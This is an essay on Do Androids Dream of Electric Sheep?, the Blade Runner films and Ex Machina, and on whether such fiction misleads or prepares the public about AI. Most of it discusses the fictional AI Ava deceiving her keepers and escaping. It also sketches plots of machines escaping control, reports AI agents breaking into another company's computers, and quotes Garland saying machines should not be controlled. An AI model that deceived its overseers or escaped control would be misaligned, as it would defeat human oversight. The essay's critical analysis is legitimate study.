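# Science fiction and public intuitions about AI: Philip K. Dick, Blade Runner and Ex Machina

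## The novel, the films and the ideas they assume

Philip K. Dick (1928–1982) was an American science fiction writer who repeatedly wrote about characters who look human but may not be, in worlds where nobody has a reliable way to check. Ridley Scott adapted Dick's 1968 novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* as *Blade Runner* in 1982. Denis Villeneuve directed a sequel in 2017, and a television series followed in November 2026. Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2015) tells a separate story, also about a man who has to decide what a machine is.

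Many people encountered artificial minds in works like these years before they used a chatbot, and they still refer to them when discussing what AI will do. In *Get a reality check on ‘Blade Runner’ and other AI visions*, published two days after the new series appeared, the journalist Alan Boyle (2026) drew on two University of Washington academics to consider whether the real world is drifting towards the fictional one. People disagree about whether referring to fiction in this way does any good, and much of the disagreement depends on plot details, such as who sets the test and who is lying to whom.

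### *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968)

The story takes place in and around San Francisco after a nuclear war has left radioactive dust over the Earth. It is set in 1992 in the first edition and in 2021 in later printings. Many survivors have emigrated to Mars or another colony, and every emigrant gets a free android servant, an artificial being that looks human. People who stay behind risk damage from the dust, and the authorities class the worst affected as "specials" and bar them from emigrating.

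In the novel, manufacturers built androids as soldiers for the war and later converted them for colony work, as Christopher Sims recounts in *The Dangers of Individualism and the Human Relationship to Technology*. When Deckard asks Eldon Rosen, the head of the largest firm, why androids have to be so lifelike, Rosen answers that the colonists wanted them that way. The androids are organic, with no metal under the skin. A bone marrow analysis would settle whether somebody is an android, but the courts do not let the police compel one, so examiners rely on the Voigt-Kampff test, which looks for involuntary signs of empathy.

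Now and then an android kills its owner and flees to Earth. Rick Deckard, a bounty hunter with the San Francisco police, earns a thousand dollars for each android he "retires", the official word for killing. Eight androids of the newest type, the Nexus-6, have escaped from Mars. Deckard's senior colleague killed two of them before another shot him, and Deckard takes over the hunt for the remaining six.

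Deckard wants the money for an animal. Most species are extinct or close to it, and every household is expected to own a live animal. People who cannot afford one keep an electric copy and hide this from the neighbours. Deckard has an electric sheep and finds it demoralising. Jill Galvan points out in *Entering the Posthuman Collective* that a live animal marks its owner as a faithful follower of the prevailing religion and, less nobly, as someone with money.

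The religion is Mercerism, and it has replaced all the others. A believer grips the two handles of an "empathy box" and enters the body of Wilbur Mercer, an old man who climbs a barren hill while unseen enemies throw stones at him. Everyone else holding the handles at that moment, on Earth or in the colonies, is there too. They hear one another's thoughts, and the stones leave real injuries. Androids cannot share this experience. Mercer's teaching permits killing only "the Killers", and leaves each believer free to decide who they are. Sims notes that Deckard finds this convenient, because an escaped android that murdered its master and has no regard for animals fits the description well enough for him to do his job with a clear conscience.

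Near the end of the book, Buster Friendly, a television host who is on the air twenty-three hours a day and is secretly an android, broadcasts an exposé. It reveals that the hill is an old film set with a painted sky, the stones are soft plastic, and Mercer is an alcoholic bit-part actor called Al Jarry. Nobody in the novel finds out who staged the hoax. Mercer still appears afterwards to John Isidore, a lonely special who has been sheltering the last three fugitives, and cheerfully admits that the sky is painted. He also appears to Deckard and warns him of an ambush. In *Hand of Wilbur Mercer*, McKee (2011) identifies this as the core of Dick's religious thought, the idea that a thing can be false and still be true.

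Critics disagree about the purpose of the empathy box. Sims sees it as a machine that restores isolated people's fellow feeling, while Galvan sees it as an instrument of the state that keeps each citizen alone in front of a screen. Parts of the novel support each reading. Deckard's wife, Iran, comes back from the box elated at having felt everyone else. When she takes hold of the handles again later that evening, Deckard is in the same room and notices how alone he is.

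The hunt begins in Seattle, at the Rosen Association, where Deckard has to find out whether the test still works on the Nexus-6. Rosen offers his niece Rachael as a subject, and the test identifies her as an android. Rosen says that she is human, so the test must be worthless. Deckard nearly believes him, but one more question shows that she is an android, which she had not known.

Back in San Francisco, Deckard kills his first target and goes after Luba Luft, who works as an opera singer. She calls the police on him. The officer who arrives takes him to a fully staffed police headquarters that he has never heard of, which has its own bounty hunter, Phil Resch. An official there named Garland (the match with the director of *Ex Machina* is a coincidence) suggests that Deckard is an android with false memories, and for some pages the reader cannot rule it out. Garland then admits to Deckard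 in private that he is an android, that the station is a front, and that Resch is an android who does not know it. Resch shoots Garland, gets Deckard out of the building, and kills Luft so coldly that Deckard believes what Garland said about him. The test shows that Resch is human. Deckard then tests himself and finds that he is human too, but that he feels empathy for certain androids, which makes him less suited to his job.

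Deckard spends his bounties on a live goat. Rachael then sleeps with him at a hotel, and afterwards tells him she has done this with other bounty hunters so that they would lose the will to kill androids. One of his remaining targets is the same model and has her face. He threatens to kill Rachael but cannot do it, yet he still kills the last three fugitives. While he is out, Rachael goes to his building and kills the goat. Galvan quotes the critic N. Katherine Hayles, who suggests jealousy or revenge as the motive and observes that neither fits the official doctrine that androids have no loyalties. At the end Deckard drives to a dead stretch of country near Oregon and finds a toad, an animal thought to be extinct. Iran discovers the control panel in its belly but prepares to look after it anyway.

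### *Blade Runner* and its sequels

Scott's film opened in the United States on 25 June 1982. He and his screenwriters, Hampton Fancher and David Peoples, kept the bounty hunter, the test and a few characters, and moved the action to a rainy Los Angeles in November 2019. They cut most of the rest, including Mercerism, Deckard's wife and the false police station. Only a few artificial animals remain, as decoration. The androids became "replicants", manufactured biological workers who do dangerous labour off-world and face death if they return to Earth. The police who hunt them are "blade runners", a term Dick never used. Isidore became J. F. Sebastian, a lonely genetic designer with a disease that ages him too fast.

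Two of the additions, a limited lifespan and implanted memories, matter a great deal for later arguments about AI. The makers expected replicants to develop their own emotions after a few years, so they built in a four-year lifespan as a safety device. Roy Batty, the leader of the fugitives, has come to Earth to get this limit lifted. Eldon Tyrell, whose corporation makes the replicants, has given the experimental model Rachael his niece's childhood memories because he thinks a past makes replicants steadier and easier to control. She believes she is human until Deckard recites memories she has never told anyone.

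Batty reaches Tyrell, learns that nothing can extend his life, and kills him. In the last sequence he hunts Deckard (Harrison Ford) through a derelict building until Deckard is hanging from a roof beam, about to fall. Batty pulls him up, though Deckard has spent the film killing other replicants for the police, and the script doesn't firmly explain why. Batty then sits down in the rain, says a few sentences about what he has seen and how the memory of it will vanish with him, and dies.

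Whether Deckard is himself a replicant depends partly on which version of *Blade Runner* a person has seen, so two people discussing the question may have seen different stories. Audiences have seen seven versions, and three are enough to show the difference. The 1982 American release has a voice-over by Ford, which the financiers added after test audiences got lost, and a happy ending in which Deckard and Rachael drive into green country and he explains that she has no four-year limit. It gives viewers little reason to doubt that he is human. The Director's Cut of 1992 removes the narration and the drive, and adds a short shot in which Deckard daydreams of a unicorn. That shot changes the meaning of a moment already in the film, when his colleague Gaff leaves a folded-paper unicorn outside Deckard's flat. If Gaff knows what Deckard dreams about, perhaps somebody implanted the dream, just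 as Tyrell implanted Rachael's memories. The Final Cut of 2007, the only version over which Scott had artistic control, keeps these changes and has a longer unicorn sequence. Scott has said that Deckard is a replicant, while Ford argued that he is human because he thought the audience needed a human being to follow.

In Villeneuve's *Blade Runner 2049* (2017), K, a replicant blade runner built to obey, discovers that a replicant once gave birth, and his superior orders him to destroy the evidence. He comes to think he was the child, then learns that he was not and that the memory that convinced him belonged to someone else. He lives with Joi, a holographic companion that a corporation mass-produces, and neither he nor the viewer can be sure whether her affection is more than a product feature.

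The eight-episode series *Blade Runner 2099* reached Prime Video on 25 November 2026 (Bannier, 2026, *Stream of the Week*). Some listings give 24 November because American viewers could start watching at 9 p.m. Eastern time that evening, according to The Streamable's *How to watch ‘Blade Runner 2099’ as soon as it drops*. In the series, replicants now rule the Earth, the remaining humans do menial work, and replicant blade runners "retire" those who resist, according to SlashFilm's *Blade Runner 2099 Review*. The heroine, Cora, is a human who poses as a replicant and becomes the partner of Olwen, a blade runner with days to live.

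### *Ex Machina* (2015)

Garland wrote and directed *Ex Machina*, which opened in British cinemas in January 2015. It has four main characters and takes place almost entirely in one location. Caleb, a young programmer at BlueBook, the world's leading search engine company, wins a staff competition for a week at the remote estate of the company's founder, Nathan. Nathan drinks heavily and lives there with a silent servant, Kyoko. He tells Caleb that he has built an artificial mind, Ava, and that Caleb is there to judge her.

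Ava has a human face and hands on a body that is visibly a machine. Caleb talks to her through a glass wall while Nathan watches on camera. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Ex Machina* counts seven of these "sessions" and notes that she reads Caleb's face at least as well as he reads hers. She is pleasant and curious while the cameras are on. Power cuts in the house shut off the cameras and lock the doors, and during one in their second session she tells him not to trust Nathan. She uses the cuts to recruit Caleb, and later explains that she causes them herself.

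Caleb learns that Nathan plans to replace Ava with a newer model and wipe her memory. He takes Nathan's keycard while Nathan is drunk, and finds recordings of earlier android women Nathan built and scrapped, and their bodies in cupboards. Kyoko peels back her skin to show him that she is a machine too. Caleb becomes so unsure whether he is human that he cuts open his own arm to check. He and Ava agree that he will get Nathan drunk again and change the security system so that the doors open during a power cut.

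Nathan has overheard the plan, and he explains the real purpose of the visit. He rigged the competition, choosing Caleb for his loneliness and decency, and designed Ava's face from Caleb's history of viewing pornography. Ava's task was to escape by winning Caleb's sympathy and using it, which Nathan would count as proof of real intelligence. Caleb answers that he altered the doors the day before. Ava walks out, and she and Kyoko stab Nathan. Kyoko does not survive the fight. Ava covers herself with skin from the older models, puts on a dress, and leaves Caleb shouting behind a locked door. She departs in the helicopter that came for him and is last seen in a city crowd. Garland never settles whether she felt anything for Caleb, or whether she feels anything at all.

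All of these works share some assumptions that are easy to miss because the plots depend on them. An artificial mind lives in one human-shaped body and can be locked in a room. It wants what a person in its position would want, usually freedom or more time. Its maker is a single company with a single owner whom the hero can meet. Joi, who has thousands of copies, comes closest to being an exception. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls it odd that Nathan, who made his fortune from dense networks, built a mind that stands alone, "just like folk but faster".

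### The Turing test

Nathan introduces Caleb's job as a Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to be worth discussing and suggested replacing it with a game. In the original form, a man and a woman sit out of sight while an interrogator puts written questions to both and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version most people now have in mind, the judge has to tell a machine from a human being by conversation alone.

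The Turing test uses written conversation to hide the machine's body, voice and face, so that the judge can assess only what it says. Passing therefore shows that a judge could not tell the machine from a person under those conditions, for that length of time, but not that the machine is conscious. Turing discussed this objection at some length and did not claim to have solved the problem of consciousness.

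Neither fictional test is a Turing test in this sense. Deckard measures a suspect's involuntary physical reactions rather than what the suspect chooses to say. Caleb objects early on that he should not be able to see Ava. Nathan replies that he wants to know whether a person who can see that she is a machine still comes to feel that she is conscious. Commentators have since named this standard the Garland test. People who say that Ava "passed the Turing test" usually mean that she met this standard or that she escaped.

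### Intuitions, expectations and forecasts

Discussions of these films also tend to conflate four different responses a viewer might have. A viewer might leave *Ex Machina* uneasy about the friendly voice assistant on her phone. Her unease is an intuition, a judgement about AI that comes to mind readily and without worked-out reasons. She can also imagine Ava in the street, meaning simply that she can picture it. She may feel uneasy and picture this, yet still think it absurdly unlikely. If she thinks that machines probably will fool their keepers and escape in her lifetime, she has an expectation. She makes a forecast only when her claim is specific enough for someone to score it by a set date, for instance that before the end of 2030 a shop will sell a robot that strangers take for a person.

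Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years machines would play his imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. Anyone could check that forecast in 2000. Dick's choice of 1992 as the setting for his novel was not a forecast of this kind. Later printings moved the date to 2021 without changing the story, which suggests that the year mattered little to the plot.

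The distinction between picturing a future and expecting it also matters for sceptics. The linguist Emily Bender, one of the two academics in Boyle's article, said there was no reason to think the future shown in *Blade Runner* "is even a possibility". That is a stronger claim than calling it improbable, and it could be true even if millions of people can picture that future in detail. Evidence that a film made a scene vivid to its audience does not show that it changed what they expect. Even someone who expects trouble from AI may never have committed to a claim that could turn out wrong.

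There are three main views of what such stories do. The first is that they mislead people, who come to treat invented events as real cases. The second is that they prepare people by letting them think through a problem, such as a machine that wins sympathy in order to escape, before they face it in life. The third, which Dick's own essays encourage, is that the stories are about people, and that the android stands for a human being who has stopped caring about others.

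## The case that these stories mislead the public

People who think science fiction misleads the public about AI disagree about AI itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an American writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that *The Matrix* makes people picture robot armies and a long struggle, when a far cleverer opponent might win at once. Emily Bender, who has nearly the opposite worry, told Boyle that anyone who sees the world of *Blade Runner* approaching gives AI too much credit. Both object to using films to answer questions about what AI will do.

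### Generalising from fictional evidence

According to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, Yudkowsky coined the title phrase in a 2003 talk to describe treating events in an invented story as if they were observed cases. When he asked people to suppose that somebody builds a very smart AI, they would ask whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, using the film as a precedent much as they might use the fall of some fourteenth-century Italian city-state. He does not accuse anyone of believing the films, and he points out that people who had watched the series did not hide in shelters on 29 August 1997, the day its machines start a nuclear war.

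A viewer of *Ex Machina* who hears that a company plans to keep a dangerous AI on an isolated computer may object that Ava got out. But Ava's escape is fictional, and Garland may have written it for reasons unrelated to how well real security works, since the film's last act depends on Nathan's security failing.

Screenwriters choose events that are tense, surprising or sad, so even a hundred films about escaping machines would be no evidence of how often machines escape. A sample is informative only if the way it was chosen is unrelated to the question. A pollster who interviews people leaving a party rally learns little about the country, however many she interviews.

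Yudkowsky admits that he has treated fiction as evidence himself. Somebody argued that the novelist Vernor Vinge did not expect brain implants to make people much cleverer, and cited a character with advanced implants who seemed unimpressive. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the man had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was making excuses for a fictional character. He allows that an author's choice is weak evidence of what the author thinks likely, but the author may have had other reasons for it.

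A novelist also has to settle every detail. A forecaster can say the stock market has a 60 per cent chance of rising, but in a story it either rises or falls. Yudkowsky parodies fiction that keeps the probabilities, with a hero whose weapon has a 30 per cent chance of being a titanium sword and a 20 per cent chance of being an iron crowbar. People then discuss all of a film's details together under one short label. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, which excluded other questions, such as how many different kinds of mind people could build.

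A writer can accept this argument and still mention a story. One commenter under the essay asked whether writers could still cite a novel about an AI whose moral programming breaks down, as an example of how this could happen rather than proof that it had. Another said they could, if they labelled it as fiction and also gave real evidence. A third worried that a vivid example would still raise people's estimate of that risk. Yudkowsky's evidence comes from his own conversations, and he gives no figure for how common the fallacy is. His argument is a strong criticism of a way of reasoning, but it is much weaker as a claim about the public.

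### Good-story bias

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described a related problem in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on the ways humanity could die out or permanently lose its prospects. He reasoned that if people's sense of what is realistic comes partly from films and novels, they will overestimate how likely a good story is, because it feels familiar. He called this good-story bias. He gave the example of films in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor, which are rare because they "wouldn't be much fun to watch". Yet he thought this ending might be much more probable than one in which human heroes beat back an army of robots.

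Correcting for this bias means giving less credence to exciting disasters and more to dull ones, and Bostrom thought the correction might raise the estimate of total risk. His list of dangers includes an AI that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. The AI has no grievance, and there is no scene in which a hero could argue with it. Ordinary experience does little to correct the public's view of AI risk because, as Yudkowsky (2008) notes, people tend to treat the small hazards they have lived through as an upper limit on how large a hazard can be.

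Bostrom introduced the bias as a supposition and ran no experiment to test it. Finding out whether films shift what people expect would require measurement. Even if the bias is real, people who know about it would know only which way to correct their expectations, not how far. Many dull futures are as improbable as the exciting ones.

### How likely is the plot of *Ex Machina*?

A detailed story makes a poor prediction even when each part of it seems reasonable. Under the conjunction rule of probability, two things can never be more likely to happen together than either is to happen on its own. The chance of a whole sequence is found by multiplying the chances of its steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. The table divides *Ex Machina* into five steps and assumes a 50 per cent chance for each. Nobody has measured these chances, and for some of the steps 50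 per cent is generous.

| Step | Assumed chance, given the steps before | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds a machine that can read and persuade people | 50% | 50% |
| Its owner gives it a human face and keeps it locked in his house | 50% | 25% |
| He brings in an outsider and lets the machine work on him | 50% | 12.5% |
| The outsider agrees to free it | 50% | 6.25% |
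| It kills its maker, abandons the outsider and disappears into a city | 50% | 3.125% |

The product is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. The table leaves out the power cuts, the stolen keycard and the helicopter. Including them would lower the figure further, although details like these make the film convincing.

Yudkowsky measures the same effect in bits, where each halving of the probability is one bit, so the five steps make a five-bit claim. He treats the future of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, as a hundred-bit claim, one possibility among 2¹⁰⁰. Someone with 98 bits of evidence would have narrowed these to four and could then reasonably ask about the capsules in particular. A person who starts the conversation by asking whether AI will be like *The Matrix* has skipped almost all of that narrowing.

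This arithmetic shows that a particular plot is unlikely, but an escape of some kind could still be likely. Suppose there are twenty different plots in which a machine escapes its makers' control, for example by charming a lonely programmer, bribing a contractor or finding a fault in the software that confines it. Suppose also that no two of them can both happen, and that each has the same 3.125 per cent chance as the plot in the table. The chance that one of the twenty happens is then 20 × 3.125 per cent, or 62.5 per cent.

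These numbers are invented, like the first set. Real possibilities overlap, and nobody knows how many there are. But the example shows that the conjunction rule gives us good reason to doubt that events will follow the plot of *Ex Machina*. It doesn't make it any less likely that a machine could deceive its keepers and escape, which we can judge only by looking at machines themselves.

An idea can appear first in a story and still be true, so sounding like science fiction does not refute it. In *Orga is not Mecha*, Heffernan (2023) writes of the "fictional origins" of AI as an existential risk and argues that literal readings of fiction do real damage. She may be right about the origins, and she can fairly demand an argument that would persuade somebody who had never seen the films. The resemblance to fiction can also make people too sceptical. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had given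 a talk about self-replicating killing machines, which the novelist Fred Saberhagen called berserkers, and found that some listeners did not take the subject very seriously, though they might worry about more ordinary threats to humanity.

### The wrong machine

Critics also object to what AI films have in common, beginning with the machine's human form. In 2017 and 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge held four workshops with more than 150 experts. The resulting report, the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), describes a strong tendency to give fictional machines human form, because people take themselves as the model of intelligence, they imagine machines doing human jobs, and film directors need actors. The report criticises Ava in particular because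 she is portrayed as a conventionally beautiful woman and her intelligence is judged by a man who has no expertise and was chosen because he will desire her.

Most real AI has looked nothing like this. The Royal Society's *The stories we all tell about technology* (2017) gives the examples of systems that help doctors detect breast cancer and emergency services respond to floods. In *Terminator won't save us* (2018), the political scientist Isabella Hermann describes a programmer who optimises narrow tasks but finds that people imagine her building Hollywood robots. Hermann blames the press as well as the films, because newspapers illustrate articles about AI with pictures of Ava and the Terminator. Her *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Science-Fiction* cites a 2019 survey by the German Informatics Society in which 76 per cent of respondents recognised the Terminator, the best-known fictional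 AI in Germany.

The criticism is right about the machinery. A viewer who expects an AI to have a single body in a single place will not look for it in software that sorts job applications. The criticism is less fair to science fiction in general. The Royal Society itself points to a sub-genre of AI without a humanlike body, including the computer in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) and the governing Minds of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels.

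The body also matters less in *Ex Machina* than it first appears to. Ava's face helps her win Caleb over, but she does it mainly by talking to him, working out that he is lonely and telling him whom to distrust. A chatbot can attempt all of this in text. When Hermann called AI a technical tool in 2018, few people had held a long conversation with a chatbot. By November 2026, Boyle mentioned in passing that some users had fallen in love with them. The film's audience may have the wrong picture of the machine and still be right to wonder what it or its owner wants from them.

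### The wrong danger

Ava and Roy Batty both kill the men who made them. Hermann argues that people who watch for this kind of revolt overlook harms that AI already causes. Her main example is predictive policing in the United States, where a program learns from records of past policing. If the police used to concentrate on Black Americans, those records make Black Americans look more criminal. The program then directs officers back to them, and the old injustice continues with the authority of a computer.

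This example would be hard to film because nobody in it wants to escape. The Royal Society notes that present problems such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and fragile digital infrastructure are often harder to turn into compelling stories. It warns that false fears could lead governments to regulate the wrong things, or people to reject useful technology. *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy?* (Hudson, Finn and Wylie, 2023) starts from the same gap between the familiar killer robot and the realistic near-term effects of automation. The project behind the paper included an analysis of almost 100 recent works of science fiction.

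*Strong and weak AI narratives* (Bory, Natale and Katzenbach, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of story. A strong AI narrative portrays machines as having humanlike or superhuman faculties, while a weak one deals with existing systems and what they do. *Blade Runner* and *Ex Machina* are strong AI narratives, but both kinds appear in fiction and in news reporting. Steven Soderbergh's thriller *Kimi* (2022), about voice assistants and surveillance, is a weak one. Newspapers spread a strong one the same year, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that LaMDA was sentient. LaMDA is a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language.

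These critics argue that strong narratives crowd out weak ones. They point to the open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. They fear that people neglect discrimination, fake images and artists' copyright while arguing about minds that might replace humanity. Hermann (2024), in *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia*, raises the possibility that warnings of extinction are a marketing ploy and a distraction, but leaves the question open.

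The policy evidence that Bory and colleagues collect does not fit the charge well. They found grand language in early policy-making, including a draft European Parliament report that compared AI to a fifth element after air, earth, water and fire, but the rules themselves addressed present-day concerns. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 singles out uses such as biometrics, education, public services and border control, and its account of risks contains no clear reference to strong AI. Decades of films about robot revolts evidently did not stop European legislators from dealing with existing systems. Bory and colleagues describe crowding out as a risk but don't measure it.

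They also concede that nobody can rule out the more dramatic futures and that public debate should include them. A stronger reply is that one remedy can address both the risk of revolt and present harms, even though the two compete for news coverage and parliamentary committee time. In Ex Machina, Nathan designs Ava's face from Caleb's private viewing history, and this misuse of personal data helps make her escape possible. A regulator who had stopped him to protect Caleb's privacy would also have made her escape harder. In the real world, an outside inspector with access to a company's systems could check them for both racial bias and deceptive behaviour on the same visit.

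Even people who worry about dangerous AI may object to how films portray it. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalls that every early article about its work on AI risk had a Terminator in it. She wants to get rid of that image because she thinks real systems have no malice. However, some participants in the Royal Society's workshops thought that public fear of nuclear power had helped make its engineers pay attention to safety.

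The complaint is strong only if the fear is false, which has become harder to assume. Bory and colleagues class all existing systems, including language models, as weak AI confined to narrow tasks. That label doesn't fit the technology of 2026 well. AI has solved mathematical problems that people had long failed to solve, and AI agents, which use software tools to take actions over many steps, have broken into another company's computers.

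### The wrong culprit

Those break-ins are the background to Bender's main objection, which is that portrayals of AI make programs sound responsible for what people do. She said that talk of rogue agents hacking things builds a story around "what's fundamentally companies doing cyber crimes". Ryan Calo, a law professor whom Boyle interviewed with her, added that technology can hide the people behind it, and that describing it as if it were a person makes them even harder to see.

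In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) makes a broader version of the argument, though he is writing about public debate, not fiction. He argues that agency requires an intention of one's own, an understanding of the situation, a conscious decision between alternatives and, ultimately, responsibility. AI systems get their aims from outside, and when one fails, its makers modify it as they would any other tool. Calling such a system an agent therefore draws attention away from the company or authority that built or deployed it.

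Calo notes that the main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires some level of intent. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's engineers intended their software to break into anything, and the act does not currently criminalize recklessness. Calo argues that some of these experiments are close to reckless, and that it should be a crime to create conditions in which a breach of federal law is reasonably certain. Some members of Congress want to change the law along these lines.

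But Rehak's argument also shows why one cannot simply replace "the agent did it" with "the company did it". A company is reckless when it knows that its system may do something harmful that nobody ordered, and goes ahead anyway. To prove this, a prosecutor would have to describe in detail what the system did and which steps it chose without instruction. Similarly, a court can hold a dog's owner responsible while accepting that the dog did the biting. Rehak's four conditions are a reason not to put a program on trial, but investigators can still record what it did.

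The charge that these films blame the wrong culprit is only partly fair, because viewers who blame the machine have missed much of either film. Tyrell and Nathan both treat the beings they make as things to use and discard. Hermann (2020), in *Beware of fictional AI narratives*, reads *Ex Machina* as a film about suppression and deception in a world run by men, and the replicants as slaves whose treatment reflects a fear of oppression in an economy organised for profit.

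Neither film shows an institution that holds the makers to account. In Blade Runner, the Los Angeles police treat an escaped replicant as a crime in itself. Deckard goes to the Tyrell Corporation to try out his test, and nobody there is under suspicion. Tyrell and Nathan face consequences only when their creations kill them. When Boyle raised the idea of calling government AI investigators "blade runners", Bender objected that under that name they would be investigating the replicants instead of the people, which is what Deckard does.

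## The case that these stories prepare the public

Someone who thinks nothing in *Ex Machina* will ever happen can still learn from it. This is different from citing a film as a precedent, which Yudkowsky objects to. Similarly, a fire drill can show people that the back door sticks, even though nobody expects a fire that morning. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) quotes the novelist Frederik Pohl's remark that a good science fiction story should predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam".

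Defenders of fiction see it as useful for thought experiments and rehearsals. In a thought experiment, people imagine a case to find out what they believe, or whether their beliefs fit together. In a rehearsal, they practise a decision before they have to make it. Viewers of *Ex Machina* can do both by asking whether Ava is conscious and what they would do in Caleb's place when she asks for help. Neither use requires the plot to be likely, so the arithmetic that makes the film a poor forecast does not count against it here. Whether Garland set up the case well matters much more.

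### How Garland came to the story

Garland had a friend interested in neuroscience who sided with the physicist Roger Penrose. Both thought that consciousness involves something nobody yet understands, and that this will turn out to rule out sentient machines. In Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots*, Garland says that he instinctively disliked this idea and began reading about AI to keep up with his friend. He came across *Embodiment and the Inner Life* (2010) by Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. Shanahan proposed treating consciousness as a physical matter and continuing until he reached a metaphysical barrier, which he did not expect to find. Garland had the idea for the film while trying to follow these arguments.

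Shanahan's book draws heavily on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who asked what part words like "conscious" play in ordinary life. Shanahan explains in Y Combinator's *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017) that people normally treat others as fellow creatures because of how those others behave, without first working out that they are conscious. In the same way, Caleb begins over the week to treat Ava as if she were conscious, though he never reasons his way to that conclusion.

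Garland emailed Shanahan in 2013 and sent him the script, which Shanahan remembers as about 95 per cent finished. Shanahan corrected a few phrases, but he told Smith in *Imperial researcher talks about his involvement in the film Ex-Machina* that his main influence had come earlier, through the book. He also wrote the code that appears on screen when Caleb reprogrammes the doors. Running it produces the book's ISBN, according to Holmes in *Ex Machina Hidden Easter Egg and Interview with Murray Shanahan*.

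One correction did change the film. Garland regretted that he hadn't had the science in an earlier script, *Sunshine*, properly checked, so he showed this one to several people who could challenge it. One of them, whom he does not name, pointed out that a Turing test needs blind controls. Garland then wrote a speech admitting that Caleb's task is not a Turing test. The standard that philosophers later named after Garland seems to have started with this change to the script.

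Garland thought of the film partly as preparation. He told the American radio network PRI that the question was now "how are we going to deal with it" when conscious machines arrive, rather than whether to build them. He told Scientific American that sentient machines would have rights and that people should not try to control them.

### Nathan's two tests

Nathan runs two tests at once and tells Caleb about only one of them. Both differ from Turing's game in several ways.

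| | Turing's game | The test Caleb knows about | The test Nathan conceals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | An interrogator | Caleb | Nathan |
| What the judge observes | Written answers from two hidden players | Ava's face, body, voice and conversation | Ava and Caleb, on camera |
| Question | Which player is the machine? | Does Caleb feel that Ava is conscious? | Can Ava use Caleb to get out? |
| How to check the machine's success | Compare the interrogator's guess with the players' identities | Ask Caleb | See whether she gets out |

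Unlike a program in Turing's game, Ava gains nothing by passing for human, because Caleb knows she is a machine. Shanahan complained to the games magazine The Escapist that chatbots can seem human by being eccentric or silly, and he thought Caleb's test was much better for this reason. To pass it, Ava has to seem conscious to Caleb even though he knows what she is.

However, Nathan also lets Caleb see and hear Ava, which Turing's rules prevented. If Caleb comes to feel that she is conscious, either her conversation or her face may have persuaded him. A more careful experimenter would have told him she was a machine and let him talk to her in writing for some days before they met.

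Nathan also leaves out Turing's human player. Turing's interrogator must decide which of two players is human, so a tendency to see everyone as human does not help him. Caleb's test would not expose a judge who sees a mind in everything. In AI Podcast's *Ava's Smile*, Garland says people are particularly bad judges of consciousness because they so readily project it onto things that lack it, such as a computer that seems spiteful when it goes wrong.

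The biggest change from Turing's game is that Caleb has to judge whether Ava is conscious. The organiser of Turing's game knows which player is the machine and can tell the interrogator whether he got it right, but nobody can tell Caleb, not even Nathan, who built Ava. When a machine passes the Garland test, the result shows only that the judge came to believe it was conscious. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) therefore calls the test neutral about whether the machine really is conscious.

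Some people credit the name "Garland test" to Shanahan and others to Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex. The evidence favours Shanahan. He opened an April 2015 paper, *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, with Nathan's line about the test, and in 2017 he told Y Combinator, "So I call that the Garland test." When he defines the test in his 2024 paper, he cites his own work from 2016 and a 2021 book by Seth. Imagining the Digital Future's *Dangers arise as AI becomes humanlike* quotes Seth referring to the "so-called Garland Test", which suggests that he does not claim to have invented the name.

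The two men disagree about what could settle whether a machine is conscious. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth assumes that there is a fact of the matter, which does not depend on what people agree to say. Shanahan thinks that people would have to spend a long time with such a machine, study how it works and argue about it, and that if they came to agree, there would be nothing further to discover. The week that Caleb, a lonely programmer, spends with Ava could start that process. On Seth's view, everyone could come to agree with Caleb that Ava is conscious and still be wrong.

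Nathan's concealed test avoids this dispute because anyone can see whether Ava has left the building. Another advantage is that Caleb does not know Nathan is studying him, so he cannot adjust his behaviour. *Robotic Pollocks in the Age of Amazon* quotes the screenplay, in which Nathan lists what Ava needed to escape: "self-awareness, imagination, manipulation, sexuality, empathy". He then asks what true AI could be if this isn't it.

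Several words on that list have two meanings. "Empathy" can mean sharing Caleb's feelings or just predicting them, and Ava only needs to predict them. "Self-awareness" can mean having an inner life or having accurate information about her own situation, such as which doors lock during a power cut. If two Avas behaved identically but only one had experiences, both would win Caleb over and escape, so nobody could tell from the escape which one Nathan had built.

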